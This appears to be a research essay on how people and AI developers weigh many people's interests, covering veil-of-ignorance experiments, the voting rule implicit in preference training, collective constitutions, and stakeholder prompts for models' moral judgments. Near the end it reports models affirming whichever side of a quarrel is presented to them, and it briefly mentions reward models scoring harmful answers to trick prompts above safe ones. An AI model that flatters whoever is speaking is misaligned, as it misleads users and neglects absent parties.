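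*The Darker Side of Perspective Taking*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, reports on an experiment involving a baking contest with a limited supply of high-quality chocolate chips. Participants who thought about what would be fair for everyone judged a smaller share to be fair for themselves than participants who thought only about their own fair share, but they took more chips.

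Epley describes another experiment, in which four people represented fishing groups that depended on the same stock of cod. If they all caught as much as they could, the stock would collapse. They discussed a fair solution for 25 minutes, and then each decided how much to catch. Those who first considered what each of the others would think was fair became more distrustful, and their decisions would have collapsed the stock fastest. People in such conflicts tend to overestimate how selfish others are, so carefully imagining a rival's view can do more harm than not considering it at all.

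The relationship between the parties seems to matter a great deal. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy* reports an experiment in which people imagined negotiating with someone they knew. Considering the other side's likely tactics made participants more willing to use ethically questionable tactics themselves if that person was a competitor, but made no difference if it was someone they had cooperated with.

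Perspective taking can also make people more generous in a negotiation. *Measured but not induced perspective-taking predicts success in coalition Formation* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,446 participants, based on a game about companies sharing cargo space to reduce the number of trucks on the road. Participants told to take the others' perspective proposed larger coalitions and made offers that were better for other parties, but they did not earn more. In this game, unlike the fishing exercise, players gained by being included in a partnership, which may be why thinking about the others led to better offers instead of more distrust.

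### Choosing without knowing who you are

Researchers have also tested whether Rawls's veil of ignorance makes people less partial.

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 participants. In one dilemma, a hospital could save nine patients by taking oxygen away from another. Some participants first considered what they would want if they could turn out to be any of the ten. They were then more likely to favour saving the nine in the original dilemma than participants who had skipped this step. The exercise also shifted real donations towards a more effective charity. Huang and colleagues found that ordinary perspective taking could not explain these changes.

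Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, ran five studies with 2,508 participants. In a group harvesting task where some members were in a better position than others, participants chose whether an AI assistant would follow a principle of helping the worst-off or one of increasing the group's total harvest. Participants who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them.

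The veil moved people towards the greatest total benefit in one set of experiments and towards helping the worst-off in the other. These results are compatible because the choices were different. Each of the ten patients stands to lose the same thing, so it's natural to save as many as possible, but in the harvesting task the larger total came from helping people who were already ahead. The veil can stop people from favouring themselves, but it doesn't settle the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls.

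Participants in this exercise did not have to guess anyone's opinion, because they knew what was at stake, whether it was a life or a share of a harvest. In the shopping street example, someone behind the veil would still need to know how much the noise bothers residents. If they wrongly believed that residents would welcome a bus lane, they could make a bad choice even if they were completely impartial.

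### What could carry over to a language model

The result about accuracy probably depends least on human psychology, because imagining a person adds no new facts about them, whoever or whatever does the imagining. A model may have learned far more about shopkeepers and commuters than most people know, and an instruction to consider each of them may lead it to use knowledge it would otherwise leave out. But if neither its training nor the prompt contains anything about the residents of this street, imagining them more vividly won't reveal whether they would rather have cars or buses. The experiments tested people, so they can't show how accurate a model's guesses are, or whether its confidence is a better guide to accuracy than people's confidence is.

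Models could also make self-centred judgments, but in a different form. A model has no everyday concerns of its own, such as catching a bus, but its training may have given it a default outlook that it applies to everybody. The findings about concern are harder to apply to models because they rest on people's reports of their own feelings.

Reactive egoism depends on self-interest. The bakers wanted the chocolate chips for themselves, while a model that advises a city gains nothing from the street. The problem could return if a model negotiated for a client and made harsher demands because it expected the other side to be greedy. It could also affect the virtual bargaining that Levine and colleagues propose. A model that imagines all the parties as more selfish than they really are may conclude that they would never accept a deal they would have welcomed.

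Some of the reasons people don't ask others for their views, such as wanting to show how well they know a friend, are specific to humans. But overconfidence could affect people who use a model to simulate those views. A city that already has a detailed, believable simulation of its residents may see little reason to pay for a survey.

The veil of ignorance works partly by hiding people's own interests from them, which is less necessary for a model with no stake in the outcome. But the model's answers might still favour the person it's talking to. If a shopkeeper asks whether a plan for their street is fair, the model could apply the veil by checking whether it would give a resident the same answer.

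## How do AI developers aggregate the preferences of many people?

A chatbot's answers partly reflect the choices of people its users have never met. Developers train models on the preferences of many raters, who are usually asked to choose between answers. Some projects have instead combined people's votes on written principles or their judgments about moral dilemmas.

### From many choices to one score

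Halpern and colleagues set out the usual steps of preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater picks the better answer from a pair. If raters rank several answers, the developer splits each ranking into pairs.
3. The developer fits a reward model to these choices, so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often raters prefer one to the other.
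4. The developer trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

The third step normally relies on the *Bradley-Terry model*. If *r*(*y*) is the score of answer *y*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers *y* to *z* is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly between them. With a gap of 1, it predicts that 73% of raters will pick the higher-scoring answer, and with a gap of 2, 88%. The formula assumes that all raters share one set of scores and that any disagreement is random noise. If 30% of raters have different values from the rest, it treats their differing choices as random errors.

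Suppose raters come from the three groups on the shopping street, in the same proportions, and compare answers that recommend keeping the cars (K), adding a bus lane (B) or pedestrianising (P). If they compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0.13 for B, 0.07 for K and −0.20 for P.

| | Raters who prefer the first option | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| K or B | 65% | 48% |
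| B or P | 75% | 58% |
| P or K | 60% | 43% |

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, so the fit has to get some pairs wrong, and here it reverses two of the three majorities. But the scores give each option the same overall win rate as the raters did, which is 52.5% for K, 55% for B and 42.5% for P.

This holds in general. If an answer won more often than its score predicted, raising the score would improve the fit, so at the best fit every answer's predicted win rate matches its real one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores rank answers by how often they beat the other candidates on average, as Borda scoring does.

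*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that this holds when choices depend on *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. The rater's identity is usually hidden, because developers pool the data anonymously. So a developer who pools the choices of people with different values is applying a voting rule, even if no one chose that rule.

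Preference training, like Borda scoring, is also sensitive to which options are on the list. If the model had written two nearly identical answers in favour of the cars, each would win about 52% of its comparisons, B and P would each win about 48%, and keeping the cars would come first. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so this is a practical problem. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but the developer still has to decide how to measure similarity.

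The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. Real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters, and some can rank answer A above answer B even when every rater preferred B. Many developers also keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers before they train the reward model. In theory, this ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the street example, each option wins one contest, so all three tie.

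### How a strongly affected minority loses

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. We can add some invented utilities, on a common scale from 0 to 10:

| | Share of raters | Utility of essay tips | Utility of grant information |
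|---|---|---|---|
| High-income students | 80% | 5 | 4 |
| Low-income students | 20% | 2 | 10 |
| Average | | 4.4 | 5.2 |

The grant information has the higher average utility, but the essay tips win 80% of the comparisons and score 1.39 higher. Each comparison records only which answer a student picked, not how much the choice mattered.

Training can then make the loss worse. In an idealised version of the fourth step, training multiplies the model's starting odds of giving one answer rather than another by e^(*s* × gap), where *s* is the strength of the training. If the chatbot starts out giving both answers equally often, it will give the grant information 20% of the time when *s* is 1 and less than 2% when *s* is 3.

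These low-income students at least took part, but the data leaves out people who can't afford the product or whom the company never recruits as raters.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the scores do rank answers by average utility if individual tastes vary in the same way around every answer's average. But comparisons alone can't guarantee the right ranking, however many there are. The most extreme preferences also may not always deserve full weight, since some people may feel strongly about something dangerous.

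### How far can the result fall short?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far a training method can fall short of the best outcome for users on average. It defines a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio between the best average utility that any model could achieve and the average utility that the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 3 means that users could end up with a third of the average utility that was possible.

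The results depend on β, a number that represents how reliably people pick the answer they like more. Utilities run from 0 to 1. If β is 5, someone who gains a full point from one answer over the other picks it 99% of the time, and someone who gains only 0.1 picks it 62%.

Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose that 20% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from all the others, while the remaining 80% get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. But with β at 5, every answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, so the comparisons don't distinguish the special answer from the rest. This happens because each person in the minority has ten times as much at stake as each person in the majority, but the minority's choices are only about four times as far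 from an even split.

More generally, if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10. For large β, the worst case for ordinary preference training is at least about twice as bad, even without the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

With the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially in β. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, most people love answer C, slightly like A and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority wants only B. Nearly all the comparisons set A or B against C. A and B both lose heavily, but the minority's votes lift B's score above A's. If the starting model almost never gives C, and the penalty keeps it that way, training effectively chooses between A and B, and it favours B even though most people prefer A.

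These are worst cases, so they don't measure how much a typical chatbot's users lose. They also depend on the assumption that a utility of 1 is worth the same to every person, which raises the problem of interpersonal comparison again.

### Choosing the rule on purpose

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, by Vincent Conitzer and 11 co-authors, argues that if training always involves some aggregation rule, developers should choose a good one. They expect a deliberate choice to produce fairer systems that more people accept. They also expect more accurate answers to factual questions, because a varied group is less likely to overlook something.

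One proposal is to have a jury of raters rank the same answers, then combine the rankings by an openly stated rule before training the reward model. Another treats ethical principles as voters. The system would learn to rate answers by each principle separately, and a rule would combine the ratings.

The choice of rule also affects whether raters have a reason to be honest. Suppose three people rate an answer out of 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. If the system uses the average, the first rater can lower the result from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. If it uses the middle rating, the result stays at 6 whatever that rater reports.

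Conitzer and his co-authors also want developers to think harder about whom they ask. Developers have mostly recruited raters through crowdwork platforms and contractors, which leaves out nearly everyone the system will affect. Small children and animals would need someone to represent them.

Arrow's theorem still applies when developers choose an aggregation rule deliberately, and experts will still disagree about which rule is best. But developers can't defend the rule, and other people can't object to it, unless they know what it is.

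### Keeping disagreement visible

Several methods avoid reducing everyone's preferences to a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range can mean that raters disagree.

They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which criterion each rater had used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. One version of the new method, which judged each answer by the bottom of its predicted range, did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Judging by the bottom of the range protects whoever objects most, but it could also give the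 grant information a low score, because most raters disliked it.

In 2025, Halpern and colleagues described a method that fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the split among raters. In the street example, three reward models with weights of 40%, 35% and 25% would reproduce all three majorities exactly. A chatbot could then present several answers side by side, or vary its answers in proportion to the weights.

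*Nash learning from human feedback* doesn't use scores. It trains the model towards a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a majority comparison. For the street, that mix is K 50% of the time, B 20% and P 30%. Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee lower distortion than this one from one comparison per person. Mixing makes sense for a chatbot that answers thousands of people, but the city is deciding about only one street and would have to pick an option by lottery.

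A model can serve people well on average and still serve one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list that the developer draws up in advance. The groups can overlap, and the model can give different answers to people in different groups. With enough data, each group's distortion is no worse than the unavoidable limit for the whole population. If nearly all members of a group have the same favourite answer, and training allows the model to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

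Brodkey and colleagues tested this method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Both figures are far lower than the theoretical worst cases, but choosing a coffee is a low-stakes decision. The method protects only groups that the developer has listed and can recognise from what it knows about its users. It also requires more comparisons as the smallest group gets smaller.

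Developers could also ask each person for more comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, collecting two comparisons per person instead of one can reveal the mix of types of people in the population. A developer could then train for average utility, the Nash product or any other stated goal.

### Voting on principles

People can vote on the principles a model should follow instead of comparing its answers. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked members of the American public to help write a "constitution" for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

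The participants were 1,002 adults who matched the American population by age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own, and they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators kept 275 of the statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements, and demands that training on principles couldn't meet, such as reporting illegal activity.

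The software sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. Huang and colleagues then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 86% of each group agrees, the score is 0.74. If one group is twice as large as the other, and 99% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller agree, overall agreement is still 86%, but the score is 0.59. Like the Nash product, this score is higher when support is broad than when it is lopsided.

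Statements needed a score of about 0.723 to be included in the public constitution. The team chose that threshold so that the constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring is stricter than that, since the larger group couldn't get a statement adopted on its own. But this protects only the two groups the software found. Someone whose views differ from both groups has no veto, and neither does a small minority spread across them.

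The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and people who compared them noticed little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It was also more likely to answer some contentious factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was a hoax, it explained the evidence, while the other model declined to answer.

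Participants voted on general principles, but a model applied them during training. It compared pairs of answers according to instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its choices replaced those of human raters. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well the finished model followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this. The team also let the model decide what to do when principles conflict. People who vote for both honesty and kindness may still disagree about what an assistant should say to someone who has written a bad poem.

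The project left out everyone outside the United States. It also screened out Americans who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had given poor-quality answers in a pilot. Their worries may have differed from those of the participants. The project didn't match the sample by race, because the survey company didn't track it.

### Using rankings to revise a rulebook

In its 2025 survey, OpenAI asked participants to rank specific answers, then inferred principles from their rankings. To compare those rankings with its Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the document. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

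OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought the document's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated process missed, such as the value people placed on recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent. But reading every response would be impractical with many more participants.

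OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) lists tailored content and erotica among the topics on which OpenAI postponed changes. OpenAI's concern about erotica was reasonable, because participants judged it without having to consider children's safety or users' emotional dependence.

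The survey excluded people who couldn't read English, and the company looked mainly for preferences that participants shared. It acknowledged that no single default will satisfy everyone and left disagreements within the group for later research. A minority could therefore take part in the survey without affecting the result.

### Pooling moral verdicts

In 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues built a voting system from the choices people made on the Moral Machine, a website that asked whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The system predicts how each voter would judge a new dilemma and combines the predictions using a voting rule. The voters were all people who had chosen to use the website, so the system had no information about the preferences of anyone else the car might hit.

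More recently, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, pooled ratings from several language models instead of human votes. The models, which included versions of Llama, GPT and Claude, rated how acceptable the behaviour was in 42,501 personal dilemmas from Reddit. They used a scale from 0 to 1 and rated the behaviour according to five moral outlooks, including justice and utilitarianism. One of the models, GPT-4o-Mini, had first summarised the dilemmas in neutral language.

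The method starts with a provisional consensus on each dilemma. It then estimates how clearly and consistently each model's scores separate acceptable cases from unacceptable ones, recalculates the consensus with more weight on the consistent models, and repeats these steps until the consensus stops changing. If a model's verdicts under one of the moral outlooks still differ strongly from the consensus, further training adjusts how the model represents that outlook's name, to bring its verdicts closer.

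Yuan and colleagues say they are aiming for coherence rather than moral truth, and "reliable" here means consistent with the other models. If most of the models share a mistake, perhaps because they learned from similar text, the method will give that mistake more weight and may train it into a model that had avoided it. Neither the people in the dilemmas nor the Reddit users who had discussed those dilemmas had a vote.

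Pooling models may also make moral questions look more settled than they are. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models the same 14 choices between two patients who needed a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. People went against the majority's choice in 17.3% of their answers. Across eight models, each of which answered the full set 60 times, the figure ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. Repeated answers from one model aren't a sample of different people, so we should expect some of this gap. But if many hospitals consulted the same model, nearly all of them would get the same answer to questions on which about one in six human answers went against the majority.

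## Do models judge better when told to consider each stakeholder?

A developer who has no votes to work from can still prompt a model to consider the people a decision affects. The usual instructions are to list the stakeholders, describe what each one wants and feels, trace the consequences for each, and then decide.

In an example from *Skin-in-the-Game* (Sel, Shanmugasundaram and colleagues, 2024), someone lies about having a stomach ache so they can leave work early. A model given a plain prompt found nothing wrong with this. When given the longer instructions, it listed the employer and the co-workers, simulated the perspective of a co-worker with extra work to do, and judged the lie to be wrong.

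### An early version

People with "skin in the game" bear the consequences of their own decisions, which is supposed to make them decide more responsibly. A model bears no consequences, so Sel and colleagues have it imagine that it does. They ask it a series of questions, one at a time:

1. Who are the stakeholders? Imagine being the main character.
2. What are the main character's motives, and does society accept them?
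3. What are all the possible consequences for each stakeholder?
4. Imagine being each stakeholder in turn. How much does the action help or harm you?
5. What are the best and worst possible outcomes, and how likely are they?
6. How would you summarise the outcomes?

Finally, the model judges whether the action is right or wrong for the "collective good" of all the stakeholders.

In the formal version, the model picks the action with the highest expected value of

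Agg(*u*₁(*x*), …, *u*ₙ(*x*))

Here *x* is a scenario that might follow from the action, *u*ᵢ(*x*) is stakeholder *i*'s utility in that scenario, and Agg is an aggregation rule. Sel and colleagues mention protecting the worst-off and Nash's bargaining solution as possible rules, but their prompts don't include either. The model simulates the stakeholders and then weighs their interests using its own judgment.

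Sel and colleagues also prove a limit on how wrong the model's estimate of an action's value is likely to be. Imagining more scenarios reduces part of the error, but not the part that comes from misjudging what is likely to happen. The proof assumes that the model has the right utilities and combines them in the right way, which are the hardest things to get right in a case like the shopping street.

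They tested the method on three sets of short moral questions. In the first, Moral Scenarios, the model reads two unrelated situations and decides whether the main character did something clearly wrong in each, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the other two, the model decides which of two actions is wrong.

| Accuracy, plain prompt → all the questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B |
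|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Scenarios | 42% → 71% | 78% → 86% | 38% → 58% |
| Moral Stories | 86% → 94% | 84% → 96% | 60% → 85% |
| Commonsense Morality | 81% → 96% | 97% → 99% | 66% → 94% |

All these models improved, though GPT-4 had little room to do so on the third test. Three of the four older models in the study scored close to chance on most tests, with or without the extra questions. All of these models are now old, so the size of the gains is weak evidence of how much current models would improve.

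### Which questions helped?

To find out which questions mattered, Sel and colleagues started with a short version and added questions one at a time.

| Last question added | GPT-3.5, Moral Scenarios | GPT-4, Moral Scenarios | GPT-4, Commonsense Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | 42% | 78% | 97% |
| Motives | 56% | 66% | 88% |
| Imagine being each stakeholder | 64% | 73% | 89% |
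| Best and worst outcomes | 68% | 75% | 88% |
| Summary | 69% | 80% | 85% |
| Right or wrong for the collective good | 71% | 83% | 99% |

Imagining each stakeholder raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 8 points on Moral Scenarios, and by 10 or 11 points on the other two tests. It also raised GPT-4's accuracy on Moral Scenarios, but an earlier question about motives had lowered it by 12 points, and GPT-4 was still less accurate than with a plain prompt. On Commonsense Morality, GPT-4 stayed below its plain-prompt score until the last question, which raised its accuracy from 85% to 99%.

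These figures depend on the order of the questions, because Sel and colleagues didn't test the full procedure with only the imagining step removed. They did test a shorter version that kept the imagining but dropped the separate questions about motives and consequences, and accuracy on Moral Scenarios fell from 71% to 59%. When they condensed the whole procedure into a single message, accuracy was 20%, less than half that of the plain prompt. Accuracy seems to depend on the model working through the questions at length, whatever they are about.

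The best evidence that the content of the questions matters comes from a comparison with another method, which asks the model to invent and answer "what if" questions over several turns. On Moral Scenarios, GPT-4 scored 86% with the stakeholder questions and 60% with the "what if" questions. But the "what if" method had fewer turns and did worse than a plain prompt, so it was a weak baseline there. On Commonsense Morality, GPT-3.5 scored 96% with either method.

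### Whose perspective is most justified?

Chakraborty and colleagues tested a shorter stakeholder prompt. The model identifies the stakeholders and their emotions, needs, biases and social roles, works out how each sees the situation, and decides whose perspective is "most justified". It then summarises its reasoning and gives a verdict.

Asking for the most justified perspective is closer to Scanlon's comparison of individual objections than to adding up welfare. If a model decides the residents of the shopping street have the strongest case, these instructions don't require it to work out how much their preferred plan would burden everyone else.

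Chakraborty and colleagues tested this prompt on only two of their 12 models, which had 8 billion and 12 billion parameters. Across four datasets, it did about as well as a prompt to evaluate the situation step by step. Both did worse than a prompt to reason from "first principles" by breaking the situation into basic truths and building a conclusion from them. The researchers therefore tested first-principles reasoning, but not stakeholder analysis, on all 12 models.

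The larger comparison is still relevant to stakeholder prompts. Asking models to give reasons before their verdict raised accuracy by 3.6 points over asking for a verdict alone. A prompt that combined a list of human values with care ethics, a moral theory centred on empathy and relationships, raised it by 3.7 points, so the emphasis on care added almost nothing to the gain from giving reasons. First-principles reasoning raised accuracy by 7.3 points. The printed template for this prompt includes the correct label, probably left over from a later stage when large models wrote training examples for a small one. Chakraborty and colleagues say that the tested models had to work out the label themselves, and many of the models' scores were below 70%.

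### Agreeing with the majority

In both studies, a judgment is "better" if it matches the dataset's label. The Moral Scenarios questions ask what is wrong "according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". The Moral Stories pairs contrast behaviour most people endorse with behaviour most people disapprove of. The labels therefore already aggregate many people's judgments, and a model scores well by predicting those labels.

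If imagining stakeholders raises a model's score, then it helps the model predict the majority's view. That is useful to know, but it can't show that simulation is a better method than aggregation. The answer key was made by polling a population and taking the majority's answer, so anyone who did the same with that population would get a nearly perfect score.

Such a test can even penalise good simulation. If the shopping street were a question on the test and the answer key came from a plurality vote, the correct answer would be to keep the cars. A model that accurately simulated how strongly the residents felt, and chose to pedestrianise the street for that reason, would be marked wrong.

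Some of the labels don't represent a majority view. For one of the datasets that Chakraborty and colleagues used, GPT-4 supplied the labels and human annotators checked them. Another dataset includes the annotators' descriptions of themselves, such as "I am the manager of a bakery", and the model reasons as that person would. Matching this kind of label tests how well the model simulates one individual, and gives little evidence about whether that individual is right.

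To find out whether simulating stakeholders leads to better decisions, researchers would need a standard that doesn't come from a vote. For example, they could show the people affected each decision and the reasons for it, then ask them which decisions they could accept. They would also need to compare the stakeholder questions with equally long questions about something else.

### Expert checklists

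*MOREBENCH* (2025) grades a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. In some of its 1,000 dilemmas a person asks for advice, and in others an AI agent must act. For each one, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed them. The 23,018 criteria cover whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations, weighs them logically, presents them clearly, gives useful guidance and avoids recommending harm. Important criteria count for more, and some deduct points. Another language model checks each answer against the criteria.

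Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas to check that the criteria didn't favour one side. The two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. A model could therefore disagree with most people and still do well, which wasn't possible on the earlier tests. "Better" on this test depends on what 53 experts consider good reasoning. More than half of them were from the United States, and about three quarters were men.

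Across 14 models, reasoning met an average of 53% of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations and 48% of those for weighing them logically, but 81% of those for avoiding harm. A stakeholder prompt usually leaves the weighing to the model, so listing more stakeholders might not improve the decision much.

*MOREBENCH* doesn't compare prompts, and a stakeholder prompt might score well on it partly by making answers longer. The largest model in each family did not get that family's highest ordinary score. One likely explanation is that smaller models write out more of their reasoning and so meet more criteria. A second version of the score corrects for length.

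A good score on a checklist also doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the verdict. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them for the right reasons). It draws on work by Haas and colleagues, who warn that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. A model could easily produce a list of stakeholders this way.

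### Covering more viewpoints

In healthcare, Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, measured a different outcome, how many of the relevant values an answer mentions. For each health dilemma, a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, generates six characters, each with a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stakeholder role. For example, a "Public Health Steward" is a utilitarian who represents public health systems. A smaller model writes a comment as each character, and the main model summarises the comments in one answer.

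This raised the share of relevant values that Qwen2.5-7B covered from 32% to 44%. Five of the seven models improved. The other two covered fewer values than they had without help. Gemma-7B fell from 39% to 30% and ChatGPT from 27% to 21%. Summarising other people's comments may have led them to leave out points they would otherwise have made.

The number of characters explains only part of the improvement. Qwen2.5-7B made almost half of its total gain with a single character, when it covered 38% of the values. One character can't represent several stakeholders, so some of the improvement probably came from the extra text or from DeepSeek-R1's help. Going from three characters to six added less than one point.

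The human judges usually preferred the new method's answers to the unmodified models', but these judges were two of the co-authors, and their agreement with each other was modest.

Covering many values is useful when a model explains a controversy to a patient. It matters less when the model has to choose, because an answer can mention every value and still give too much weight to a minor one. Covering more values also does not show that any real group holds the view the model attributes to it.

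### People the prompt doesn't mention

How well a stakeholder prompt works depends on the list of stakeholders the model produces. Sel and colleagues checked their models' lists against the characters labelled in another dataset, and the lists included all of those characters at least 90% of the time. But the labels covered only characters in the story, so the check didn't measure how often models listed people the story left out, or whether those people really had a stake.

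Models can consider people whom a story doesn't mention. The story about the stomach ache doesn't include any co-workers, but the model thought of them. In other cases, models leave out someone obvious. *MOREBENCH* gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reasoned about using AI for mental health support without considering the patients. However, the published reasoning of such commercial models is often a summary, so the model may have considered patients in a part that was left out.

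Considering more stakeholders can also cause mistakes. One test question described a person who lost both legs while serving in Iraq and parked in a space for disabled drivers. A model answered that this was wrong because it might deprive "someone who genuinely needs it". It assumed a stakeholder with a better claim and overlooked that the space was meant for people like the driver. Sel and colleagues found that excessive pessimism and unsupported assumptions together caused 59% of their method's errors on Moral Scenarios.

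Most test questions are easier than real cases because they are short and almost everything in them matters. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) scored models on whether they identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, give reasons, reach a coherent judgment and notice missing information. Models generally did better than non-experts on standard vignettes. But Kilov and colleagues conclude that such tests may substantially overestimate models, because they don't require separating what matters from a lot of irrelevant detail. A city's file on the shopping street would contain plenty of such detail, and might not mention the people on the next street.

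### Who tells the story

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually give only their own side. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested how much the way a conflict is described affects a model's verdict. They took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had a model rewrite each one in several ways without changing the conflict itself. Four other models then judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault.

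Small edits, such as altering an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5% of verdicts, no more than the 8.3% that changed when the models judged the same text again. Rewriting the narration changed 24.3% of verdicts and tended to shift blame from one party to both or neither.

The third-person rewrite changed 27.3% of verdicts, but the other rewrite, which kept the narrator's "I" and removed only the forum's special language, still changed 21.3%. Much of the effect may therefore come from the forum's style, or from differences in the instructions that went with each version, so the experiment doesn't show that models side with whoever says "I".

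An earlier study by Cheng and colleagues, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite, provides more direct evidence. When models were given opposing accounts of the same forum dilemmas, they affirmed each side in turn in nearly half of the cases, so in those cases they weren't weighing the parties' interests against each other.

Defending oneself doesn't always lead models to a more favorable judgment. One man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody when his account ended with its original question, but three blamed him when it ended instead with "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

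Asking for an explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, also changed 22.8% of verdicts. That share would probably be lower on the forum itself, because the sample had equal numbers of each kind of verdict and so contained more ambiguous cases, where verdicts change most easily. Every stakeholder prompt puts the explanation first, so if researchers compare one with a prompt that asks for an immediate verdict, some of the difference will come from the order alone.

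When they weren't told to judge, the models mostly offered support and practical advice. They blamed the narrator in 9% of cases, down from 38%, and gave no verdict in 21%. Sorting free-form advice into verdicts is imprecise, but human annotators agreed 89% of the time on whether an answer blamed the narrator. People normally use chatbots without telling them to judge or to consider everyone involved, so the person who isn't in the conversation may get the least consideration in ordinary use.

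Four models designed to reason at length, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format changed. A user who wants a steadier answer could retell the story from the other person's side and check whether the verdict stays the same.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution gives similar guidance in general terms. It asks Claude, where feasible, to act in ways that a very wide variety of stakeholders could reasonably accept, and to take seriously the perspective of those who would object. It also recommends the golden rule and the veil of ignorance as aids to thinking.

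In these passages, Claude has to simulate stakeholders by imagining who might object and why, and there is no formula for turning their objections into a decision. The wording is close to Scanlon's test but less demanding, because it covers "a very wide variety" of stakeholders rather than everyone.

Another passage is closer to aggregation. Anthropic wants Claude to keep a strong default of respecting basic norms that most people agree on, such as opposition to murder and torture. This default depends on how widely people share a norm, which Claude estimates from its training instead of counting votes.

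A separate part of *MOREBENCH* uses criteria written by experts to test how well models reason within particular moral theories. Scores for Scanlon's contractualism ranged from 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72% for the largest Qwen3 model.

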